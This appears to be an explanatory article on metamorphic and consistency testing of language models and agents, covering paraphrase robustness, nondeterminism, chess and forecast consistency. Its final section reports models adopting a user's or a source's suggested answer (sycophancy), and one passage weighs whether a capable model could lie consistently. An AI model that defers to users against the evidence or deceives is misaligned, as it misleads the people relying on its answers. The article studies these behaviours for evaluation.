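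Making many follow-up inputs from one source input creates a different problem. Suppose 100 tweets with ten follow-ups each give a violation rate of 12%. If one tweet is close to the boundary between two labels, many of its follow-ups may fail together, so the 1,000 tests contain less information than 1,000 separate tweets would. With m follow-ups per source and a correlation of r between their results, the effective number of tests is

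number of tests / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

If r is 0.5, the 1,000 tests give about as much information as 182 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 17%, instead of 10% to 14%. A tester who doesn't know r can draw 100 tweets at random with replacement, keep all ten results for each, recalculate the violation rate and repeat this many times. The spread of the recalculated rates gives the interval.

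Running a model a thousand times on one question gives a precise estimate of its behavior on that question but very little information about its behavior on others.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines got 80 different responses to the Feynman prompt at this setting.

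The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of additions can still affect the result.

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The same batch gives the same result every time, but the output looks random to a user, who can't control how many other people are using the server.

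A tiny difference matters only when two tokens have almost the same score. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 62 changes, all among the 4.3% of predictions with the closest top two scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise finds that numerical variation has a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

A longer answer is more likely to contain a changed token, and one changed token can alter everything after it. If each token has an independent 0.19% chance of changing, the rate in the experiment with 62 changes, a 300-token answer has about a 43% chance of containing at least one changed token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to leave a wider gap between the top two scores. For maths word problems, this reduced the share of answers that depended on batch size from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by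 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

The variation also depends on input length. For one model, it disappeared at 512 tokens but affected more than half of the predictions at 384 tokens in the smaller batches. A paraphrase longer than the original may therefore have a different baseline. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt produced the same text alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but different text in a batch of eight. Testers should alternate between source and follow-up runs so that changes in server load affect both equally.

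People who run their own models can remove most of this variation. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical responses with software that always adds numbers in the same order, although the software took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of graphics processors and batch sizes, and found that 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the usual 16-bit ones, nearly eliminated the differences. However, 32-bit numbers need about twice as much memory and computation, according to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty.

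Even when a model's output is perfectly repeatable, a test can exaggerate the effect of a paraphrase. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 51%, and a paraphrase lowers it to 49%. At temperature zero, the answer switches from A to B every time and the baseline is zero, so the effect looks as large as possible. At a higher temperature, users would hardly notice the change. It therefore makes sense to test a model at the temperature people will use.

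### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge a result or repeat the test:

- how the tester compared the outputs, including any threshold, judge model and instructions to the judge, and how often the method agreed with people
- the number of source inputs, follow-ups per source and runs per input
- the baseline for the source inputs and the follow-up inputs
- the size of the difference, with a confidence interval that allows for follow-ups sharing a source
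- every relation tested, including those without violations, and any correction for multiple tests
- the model version, date, temperature and seed, as well as the hardware, numerical precision and batch size if the tester controls them

For a hosted model, the tester may not know the hardware or when the company changes it. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs, and provides a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes to the system. Recording the fingerprint with every output lets the tester check whether the system changed between the source runs and the follow-up runs.

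## What the tests find in large language models and agents

One language model can do many tasks, so a tester can apply the same relation to sentiment analysis, translation and question answering. Cho and colleagues did this in what they call the most comprehensive metamorphic study of language models to date. They searched 1,024 papers for relations, found 191, and implemented 36 of them in LLMORPH, the tool that exposed GPT-4o's mistake about the cirque.

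### Half a million tests on three models

Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. Each task had 1,000 source inputs. If an input had two parts, such as a passage and a question, the researchers changed the first part, the second part and both in separate tests. They ran 561,267 tests in total.

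The average violation rate was 18%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%), followed by Llama (18%) and Hermes (21%). The task made a bigger difference, with rates from 12% for questions about a passage to 32% for naming relations. The choice of metamorphic relation mattered most of all:

| Change | Required result | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Combine "A implies B" and "B implies C" | A does not contradict C | 0% |
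| Change capital letters | Same answer | 10% |
| Add spaces | Same answer | 12% |
| Add emphasising adverbs | Stronger sentiment | 14% |
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 17% |
| Imitate keyboard mistakes | Same answer | 21% |
| Replace words with their opposites | Different answer | 27% |
| Add a negation | Different answer | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different answer | 39% |
| Swap two names in a one-way relation | Opposite relation | 80% |

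The 0% is not very impressive, because the relation rules out only one of three possible labels. The 80% is harder to interpret, because Cho and colleagues suggest that their comparison may have rejected some correct answers. If Charles I is the father of Charles II in a text, swapping the names should change the answer from "father" to "son". They list this name-swapping relation among those with many violations and few false alarms, but they reviewed only about nine of its violations by hand, which is too few to show how often correct answers were rejected.

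Most tests that required a different answer failed more often than those that required the same one. Some of these failures may be false alarms, so they don't prove that the models are bad at noticing changes in meaning. For example, an enthusiastic review may still be enthusiastic after a keyword is removed, in which case the model is right to repeat its answer. Cho and colleagues found that edits that changed too little or too much were common causes of false alarms.

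The models are old, so these rates don't describe current models. The differences between relations will probably last longer, since they depend partly on how strict each relation is and how often its transformation goes wrong.

### What labels, reviewers and reruns add

The source inputs came from labelled data sets, so Cho and colleagues could compare the metamorphic tests with an ordinary check of the source answer. The table gives approximate shares of all tests, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

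| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic test passes | 53% | 27% |
| Metamorphic test reports a violation | 11% | 10% |

The metamorphic tests flagged 27% of wrong source answers and 17% of right ones, so a violation is only weak evidence that the source answer is wrong.

Cho and colleagues present the 11% as failures that testing with labels misses, but they used the labels only to check the source answers. Most of these relations require the same answer for both inputs, so a tester with labels could have used the same labels to check the follow-up answers. Some of the 11% are also false alarms.

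The label check marked 87% of the source answers wrong in the relation-naming task, probably because the data set listed only one answer where several were correct. Without that task, the share of tests that passed despite a wrong source answer falls to about 21%.

In their description of the tool, Cho and colleagues report that a manual review found 62% of 967 violations to be real (the paper's introduction gives 937 violations). The rate of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. Invalid transformations were the most common cause. In question answering, 31% of false alarms occurred because the software failed to match "unknown" with an equivalent phrase. In naming relations, 24% occurred because both answers were correct. Earlier metamorphic studies of language software reported false alarm rates between 0% and 57%, so these results are not unusual.

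The software compared free-text answers by embedding similarity, treating two answers as the same if they scored at least 0.8 and as different if they scored at most 0.4. Taken literally, these thresholds mean that a pair scoring 0.6 fails both a test that requires the same answer and one that requires a different answer. Cho and colleagues chose thresholds that kept 75% of the real violations in a trial.

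The review sampled all combinations of model, task and relation equally, so a relation with few violations counted as much as one with thousands. Multiplying the 18% violation rate by the 62%, which gives about 11%, therefore does not reliably estimate the share of tests that found a real fault.

Cho and colleagues also reran 99,099 failing tests nine more times:

| Violations in ten runs | Share of tests |
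|---|---|
| All ten | 28% |
| Six to nine | 34% |
| Five or fewer | 38% |

They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. This seems too optimistic, because more than a third of the violations failed to recur at least half the time. They also reran only the failing tests, so we don't know how many of the passing tests would sometimes fail.

Repeated failure doesn't show that a violation is real. Among false alarms caused by invalid transformations, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of real violations. This makes sense because a question that has lost its meaning will keep getting a different answer from the original. Rerunning a test can reveal randomness, but someone still has to read the inputs to check that the transformation was valid.

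A developer who confirms a violation may not know how to fix it. In ordinary software, a failing test usually points to a faulty piece of code, but Terragni notes that the cause in a language model may lie in billions of numbers learned from data the developer has never seen. The developer can reword the instructions, filter the outputs or train the model further, but none of these is certain to work.

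Terragni therefore suggests rerunning the same tests whenever the model or its instructions change, and watching for a rise in the violation rate. False alarms do less harm here if both versions are tested on the same changed inputs, since any invalid inputs affect both. The rate could still rise without any new errors if the new model phrases its answers more freely and the software fails to recognize equivalent answers.

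### Reworded science problems

A model that solves a problem in several steps has more chances to go wrong when the wording changes. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 problems in subjects such as physics, chemistry and economics. Each problem came in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, with its facts reordered, longer, shorter, set in an academic context, set in a business context, and with an added comparison to another situation or a common misconception ("contrastive").

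Each solution's score was its embedding similarity to a reference solution. A solution counted as stable if its score differed by less than 0.05 from the score for the original problem.

| Model | Quality score | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 67.1% |
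| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% |

Hermes-4-70B had the best quality score but was the second least stable model, while Qwen3-30B was the most stable but had a mediocre score. Choosing a model for stability alone might therefore lead to worse solutions. But the quality score is a poor measure of correctness because it measures similarity to a reference solution. If a model changes its final answer from 40 to 400 and keeps the same explanation, the score will barely change. A correct solution that uses a different method from the reference may get a low score.

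De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust than smaller ones of the same family, but their figures support this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was more than twice as likely to give a stable response as the smaller one, and its score changed less on average. The larger Hermes model was also stable more often than the smaller one, but its score changed more on average.

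The contrastive version lowered the average score of every model, by between 0.088 and 0.449. De Zarzà and colleagues take this as evidence that misleading context is a general weakness. They also acknowledge that this version doesn't strictly preserve the meaning and call it a "negative control". If a problem about a car at constant speed also mentions a car that accelerates, a good solution might discuss both cars and so resemble the reference less, even with the right answer. The contrastive version should not count towards a measure of stability under harmless rewording.

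The percentages match whole numbers of responses out of 152, which is 19 problems in eight versions, so they include both the contrastive version and the unchanged problem. A single problem can change a model's result by up to 5.3 percentage points, so the smaller differences between models may be due to a few problems.

Each model answered each version once, with some randomness in its choice of words, and could write at most 1,024 tokens. Models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, may have reached this limit before they finished. The models had no tools, so the results are about solving written problems, even though the paper calls the models agents.

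### Checks for invented facts

Language models sometimes produce confident but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Looking up every claim is slow, so some tools, several of which Zheng and colleagues describe, look for contradictions among the model's own answers instead. SelfCheckGPT sends the model the same question repeatedly and flags details that vary between answers. Later tools also change the input.

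MetaQA, one of these later tools, checks a model's claim by rewriting it with synonyms and with opposites. If the claim is that the Danube flows through Prague, the rewrites might be "The Danube runs through Prague" and "The Danube does not flow through Prague". If the model labels both as true, its answers are contradictory. DrHall prompts the model for the answer in different ways, such as in several languages or with step-by-step reasoning, and uses a vote among the answers to detect and correct mistakes.

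But a model that has wrongly learned that the Danube flows through Prague will pass the test by accepting the first version and rejecting the second. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this is another case of self-consistent error.

Drowzee can expose errors that a model makes consistently, because it tests the model against outside facts. It takes facts from sources such as Wikipedia and derives new ones by logical rules. For instance, if a lake is in a certain region and the region is in Austria, the lake must be in Austria. The tool then asks the model about the derived fact. It can only find errors on subjects that the source covers, and a mistake in the source will cause a false alarm.

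Many products search a collection of documents and give the results to the model along with the user's question. MetaRAG checks whether the model's answer agrees with those documents. It splits the answer into single claims, writes a synonymous and an opposite version of each, and compares both versions with the documents. The documents should support the synonymous version and contradict the opposite one. An answer can pass this check and still be false if the documents are wrong or out of date.

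The search can also go wrong. MeTMaP tested search systems with sets of three sentences and found that the systems often matched sentences with similar structure instead of similar meaning.

When a model translates questions into database queries, a tester can run the queries for two related questions and compare the results. MRSQLGen uses relations such as inclusion, where a list of French customers who placed an order in May should be a subset of all French customers. A query can run without an error message and still break this relation. The comparison is more reliable than for ordinary text because a script can check exactly whether one list contains another.

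### Rewritten problems and memorised answers

A model can get a high score on a benchmark because its training data included the questions and answers. Testers can check for this by rewriting the problems so that a memorised answer no longer works or the text looks unfamiliar. A large fall in the score then suggests that the model relied on memorised material.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper from researchers at Apple, turned school-level mathematics problems from a popular benchmark into templates and varied the names and numbers. Changing a name should not affect the answer, and the template can calculate the new answer when a number changes. Models of the time generally scored lower when the numbers changed. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method still works with new problems.

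Turbulence applies a similar idea to programming by creating a "neighbourhood" of related questions from one template, as Zheng and colleagues explain. A model might write a correct program to add up the third to seventh numbers in a list but fail when asked for the fourth to ninth. A single question would not reveal this inconsistency.

A lower score on rewritten problems doesn't prove that the model memorised the originals, because the new versions may be harder. MT-LAPR, which tested models that repair faulty programs, found that their robustness was strongly linked to how readable the code was. Renaming a variable from "price" to "x7" doesn't change what the program does, but it makes the code harder for people to follow too.

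A tester can control for this by also rewriting problems that the model can't have seen. Suppose rewriting lowers a model's score from 90% to 78% on an old benchmark, and from 80% to 75% on problems written after its training ended. Rewriting seems to make the problems about 5 points harder, so memorisation may account for about 7 of the 12 points lost on the old benchmark. This assumes that rewriting makes both sets harder by the same amount.

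De Koning and colleagues looked for another sign of memorisation by measuring how easily a model could predict the original code, since text from its training data tends to be easier to predict. Performance fell more on the programs that the models predicted most easily. This supports memorisation as an explanation, although simple and common code is also easy to predict.

Memorisation can also make a model seem less sensitive to changes. Cho and colleagues found that their models sometimes answered surprisingly well when the follow-up input was badly garbled, and the models had probably seen the data sets in training. A model may answer a famous question correctly despite a dozen typing errors but fail on an unfamiliar one with two, so a tester who wants to know how a product will handle typing errors should use texts from the product's own users.

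### Sensitivity to wording in newer models

Newer models are probably less sensitive to the wording of questions with one clear answer, because they seldom get such questions wrong. Typing errors can still noticeably reduce accuracy, and answers to open-ended questions can still change a great deal with the wording.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made changes to common benchmarks that should not affect the right answers. Their tests included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both of which have newer successors. They grouped the changes into four kinds, found the change in each group that lowered accuracy most, and averaged the losses over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the losses in percentage points for some of the models:

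| Model | Typing, spacing and word errors | Extra characters around the question | Added personas or remarks | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models, Claude and GPT-5, lost much less performance than the others with extra characters, such as quotation marks and blank lines. With typing and word errors, Claude lost only slightly less than the best open model, and GPT-5 lost about as much as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrases caused little loss except for GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised wording may have made the questions easier.

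The losses are worst cases, so they are partly due to chance. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 90% on the original questions, and four harmless changes with no real effect give 89%, 90%, 90% and 91% by chance. Picking the worst result still gives a loss of one point.

A change in accuracy can also hide individual changes in opposite directions, much as the callback gap does in hiring. Romanou and colleagues therefore also calculate a brittleness score. They mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and divide the variance of these marks into two parts:

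total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The second part is zero if the model answers each question either correctly in all its wordings or incorrectly in all of them. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. This score was more than about 25% for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the others.

This score can be misleading when a model is very accurate. Suppose model A gets 95% of questions right in every wording and the other 5% right in half of the wordings. Model B gets 60% right in every wording, 20% wrong in every wording and 20% right in half of the wordings.

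| | Unstable questions | Accuracy | Total variance | Variance within questions | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 97.5% | 0.0244 | 0.0125 | 51% |
| Model B | 20% | 70% | 0.2100 | 0.0500 | 24% |

Model A has a quarter as many unstable questions, but its brittleness score is more than twice as high because it has so little other variance. The share of unstable questions would be more useful to most people choosing a model. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so any randomness in the answers counts as brittleness.

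Reasoning before answering helped only a little, reducing Claude's average loss for three kinds of error in the text from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points. GPT-5 might do better with more thinking, since its result in the table comes from a minimal-thinking setting.

GPT-5 did better in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the entrance test for American law schools. The study tested eight models on 1,037 questions with no special instructions, with instructions to act as an expert, and with a fixed answer format. GPT-5's accuracy was 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also stayed between 97% and 99%.

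High accuracy limits how many answers can have changed between two conditions, because the share that differ can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. For GPT-5's first two conditions, the limit is 1.2% + 1.4% = 2.6%. The limit applies only to these three sets of instructions, because the researchers did not reword the questions.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how AI search tools choose their sources, tested a task with no single right answer. It paraphrased 30 queries and compared the websites that each model cited. The cited sites changed in 13.3% of pairs for GPT-4o, 83.3% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for Gemini 3 Flash. The sites may also change when someone repeats the same query, so the figures need a baseline from repeated queries before they can show a sharp rise in sensitivity to paraphrasing.

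The figure for GPT-4o may also have a simple explanation: the model often cited no sites. Its average difference between sets of sites, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.133, the same as the share of pairs that changed (4 of 30). The two sets in each changed pair must therefore have had no sites in common, while the other 26 pairs matched exactly. This would be strange for a model that cited several sites each time.

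Wording affects even the newest models' output in creative tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how far a model's inventions depart from the familiar. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the original prompt, 6.57 with one rewording and between 3.80 and 4.50 with the other four. No score is correct, and a different phrase may reasonably suggest a different idea, so this variation isn't evidence of a fault. Comparing models with a single prompt still requires care, because the wording can matter as much as the choice of model.

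### Agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching a database or booking a flight, and uses the results to decide what to do next. It is better to compare the final state of the system, such as the bookings in the database, than to compare the agent's messages or every action. Those comparisons would raise many false alarms, because an agent can describe the same booking in different ways, and two agents can look up flights in a different order and buy the same ticket.

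*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents this way on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The agents used GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old. They completed 96.9% of the original tasks, but only 88.1% after moderate changes to the tasks, so the failure rate nearly quadrupled, from 3.1% to 11.9%. A simpler agent design was also more robust than one that reviews its mistakes and tries again.

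In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) change both the wording of requests and what the agent receives from its tools. For example, a database may return the same fields in a different order or write dates in another format. "03/04" means 3 April in one format and 4 March in another, so an agent could book the wrong day however clearly the user phrased the request. A test that changes the date format needs to state which format the tool uses, or the change would be invalid.

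They measure robustness to paraphrased requests as

prompt robustness = min(success rate on paraphrases / success rate on originals, 1).

An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 76% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.95, the second rate divided by the first. But an agent that completes 50 of 100 original tasks and, after paraphrasing, only the other 50 would get a perfect score even though every result had changed. A tester should therefore also report how many tasks changed from success to failure and from failure to success, along with the same counts from repeated runs of the original tasks as a baseline.

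Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved more. Their reliability score combines robustness with how much an agent varies between identical runs and how well it predicts its own failures. They say the last two most need improvement. The slow progress in the overall score therefore doesn't show that agents are as sensitive to wording as they were two years earlier.

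Researchers can also test agents in ways that don't apply to a single answer. Zheng and colleagues describe a test for agents that plan tasks in a simulated home. It checks whether a plan that was the best available is still the best after the scene changes, such as when an object is moved. This can expose an agent that completes every task but takes needless steps.

For multi-agent systems, Terragni proposes changing the order in which the agents run and requiring the same final answer. The test is valid only if no agent needs another's result. Two agents that check separate invoices can run in either order, but an agent that approves a payment must run after the one that checks it.

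## Consistency checks on forecasts, hard judgements and misleading cues

A tester can check whether an agent booked the right flight, but spending more on labels wouldn't reveal the true value of a hard chess position, when the best engines play far better than people, or the probability of an event in 2035.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, argue that people can find mistakes in a model's answers by comparing them, even when they cannot verify any single answer. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. To be consistent, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whatever the true probabilities are. They call such tests consistency checks and describe them as a form of metamorphic testing. They mainly use rules that hold without exception, so the checks find fewer faults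 but rarely raise false alarms.

### Chess positions

People know that a chess engine is strong because it wins games, but they can't tell whether it evaluates a particular position correctly. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, whose evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used four invariance tests:

- **Mirroring:** White and Black swap positions.
- **Board transformation:** the board turns or flips. This is valid only without pawns or castling, because pawns move in one direction.
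- **Forced move:** the player makes the only legal move, which can't change the expected result.
- **Recommended move:** the player makes the move that the engine rates best, which should hardly change the evaluation.

The table gives the share of positions whose evaluation changed by more than each amount:

| Test | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
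| Board transformation | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The first row makes Leela look less consistent than it is in ordinary play. Each position had seven rotated or reflected versions, and the researchers counted only the largest difference. They also generated the positions at random and without pawns, and such positions are rare in master games.

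A difference of 0.5 is still serious, because at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong by 0.25 or more, an eighth of the scale. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. The move was a blunder, and after it Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 0%.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each evaluation cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Stronger engines therefore seem more consistent, but their remaining faults are harder to find by chance. A genetic algorithm that looked for bad positions raised the share of differences above 0.75 from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2%.

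### Legal judgements

Bail decisions are hard to check because lawyers disagree about hard cases, and nobody learns whether a jailed suspect would have committed another crime if released. But a longer criminal record should never help someone get bail. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects from the COMPAS data, and compared each suspect's record with ten altered versions that were clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail with the better record and granted it with the worse one in at least one comparison. With ten comparisons per suspect, the rate per comparison could be as low as 0.5%.

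They also tested a classifier that predicts whether the facts of a case amount to a breach of human rights. Paraphrasing one fact at random changed only decisions that were already borderline. When they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no breach" predictions switched to "breach", while only 7% switched the other way. Testing only random facts would have made the classifier look much more stable than it was.

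### Probability rules as bets

Forecasts must obey the rules of probability. To see why, list every way the future could turn out and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of A, written P(A), is the total weight of the futures in which A happens. Every future includes either A or its opposite, and none includes both, so

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

Every future in which A and B both happen is also one in which A happens, so

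P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A trader could profit from a forecaster that breaks these rules. Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to its stated probability. It gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.50 and no rain 0.60. The trader sells it one ticket on each, for $1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket wins, so the trader pays $1 and keeps $0.10 whether or not it rains. If the probabilities added up to 0.90, the trader would buy both tickets instead.

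Now suppose the forecaster gives a team a 0.30 chance of reaching the final and a 0.40 chance of reaching the final and winning it. The trader buys the first ticket for $0.30 and sells the second for $0.40, which leaves $0.10 in hand before the match:

| Result | Trader receives on the first ticket | Trader pays on the second ticket | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins the final | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
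| The team loses the final | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| The team misses the final | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that forecasts fit some probability distribution exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. The paper measures inconsistency as the largest guaranteed profit from hypothetical bets, divided by the total amount those bets could pay.

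For the rain forecasts, this is $0.10 / $2 = 0.05. It is also the smallest correction that works, since lowering both forecasts by 0.05 makes them add up to 1. At least one of the two forecasts must therefore be wrong by at least 0.05.

Fluri and colleagues applied four rules to forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They called a violation strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Example | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
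|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Women will, or will not, hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question about banana exports | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Under Bayes' rule, P(A | B)P(B) equals P(B | A)P(A), because both are equal to P(A and B). GPT-4's high violation rate on this check is partly due to the scoring. For negation, a score above 0.2 means that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 was enough to score above 0.2.

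The researchers then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Improving a model's results on one check may therefore not improve its results on the others.

### Consistency as a guide to accuracy

A tester normally has to wait for outcomes before measuring a forecaster's accuracy. If consistent forecasters were also accurate, the tester could estimate accuracy from consistency without waiting. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

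Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared consistency with Brier scores for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used ten rules and measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee. The table gives some of the correlations, where a value near 1 means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Rule | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
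|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same forecast after a paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The third rule did well on both sets of questions, but the negation rule did not help on the news questions. The correlations for all ten rules are only slightly higher than those between the models' Brier scores and their error rates on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions (0.55 and 0.38). A second measure of violations had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the link.

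Recent models still vary widely in consistency. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 related events, each in a separate session. The events concerned a stock's next-day return, across 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

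Part of this agreement is automatic, because inconsistency itself worsens the Brier score. Changing forecasts of 0.50 for rain and 0.60 for no rain to 0.45 and 0.55, which sum to 1, lowers the average squared error by 0.0025 whether or not it rains. The models' Brier scores were also close together, between 0.197 and 0.216. Some models may have seen the actual returns in training.

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. The same effect might explain why most models did very well on two simple consistency measures in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), if those models saw all the possible outcomes of an event together. Asking each question in a separate session is closer to ordinary use, since different people ask different questions.

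Forcing forecasts to be consistent does little for accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that combines GPT-5.1 with a news search. Moving its forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training removed every inconsistency when it reconciled the forecasts, but made the score 4.0% worse. The best method, a model trained to reconcile forecasts by examining the reasoning behind them, improved the score by 9.3% but left some inconsistencies. Without that reasoning, the gain was only 2.7%.

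Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It would pass all of these checks, and so would an expert who applied the same false theory to every question. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect lies, assuming that it is easier to give consistent answers when telling the truth. That assumption seems doubtful for a capable model with a well-prepared story, though it may hold for a liar who improvises.

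### A user's opinion

Andrews and Sarkar also added remarks to their requests that should not have affected the forecasts. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less consistent. One of the two largest effects came from a remark in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of 70%. A model that moves every forecast towards 70% will break the negation rule, because an event and its opposite can't both have that probability.

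Researchers call excessive deference to a user's beliefs sycophancy. To test for it, they ask a factual question with and without the user's opinion and check that the answer stays the same. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did this with multiple-choice questions, and also attributed the same claims to sources such as an expert or a textbook. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggested answer:

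| Who made the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A source described as trustworthy | 27% | 98% |

Sonnet 5 looks far more sycophantic, but these rates also count the times a model accepted a correct suggestion. In half of the questions, the model had been right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half it was the reverse. A model would therefore score 50% whether it accepted only the correct suggestions or only the wrong ones. Opus 5 also seldom changed its answer when a trustworthy source disagreed, so its low rate may partly reflect a general tendency to keep its first answer.

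A tester should therefore report changes from a right answer to a wrong one separately from changes in the other direction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls the first kind "regressive" and the second "progressive". It also makes sense to pair the invariance test with a directional expectation test, in which the model must change its answer when given strong evidence for another one.

An opinion can be real evidence, so even a change in response to the user alone may be reasonable. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 80% and answer B 20%, and the user believes B. If users like this one believe B 60% of the time when B is right and 30% of the time when A is right, Bayes' rule gives

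P(B given the user's opinion) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 33%.

The model should become less confident but still answer A. If the user is a specialist for whom the figures are 90% and 10%, the probability of B is 69%, and the model should switch to B. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' changes in probability with those that Bayes' rule requires. Its data don't include true values for the strength of the evidence, so the comparison depends on estimates.

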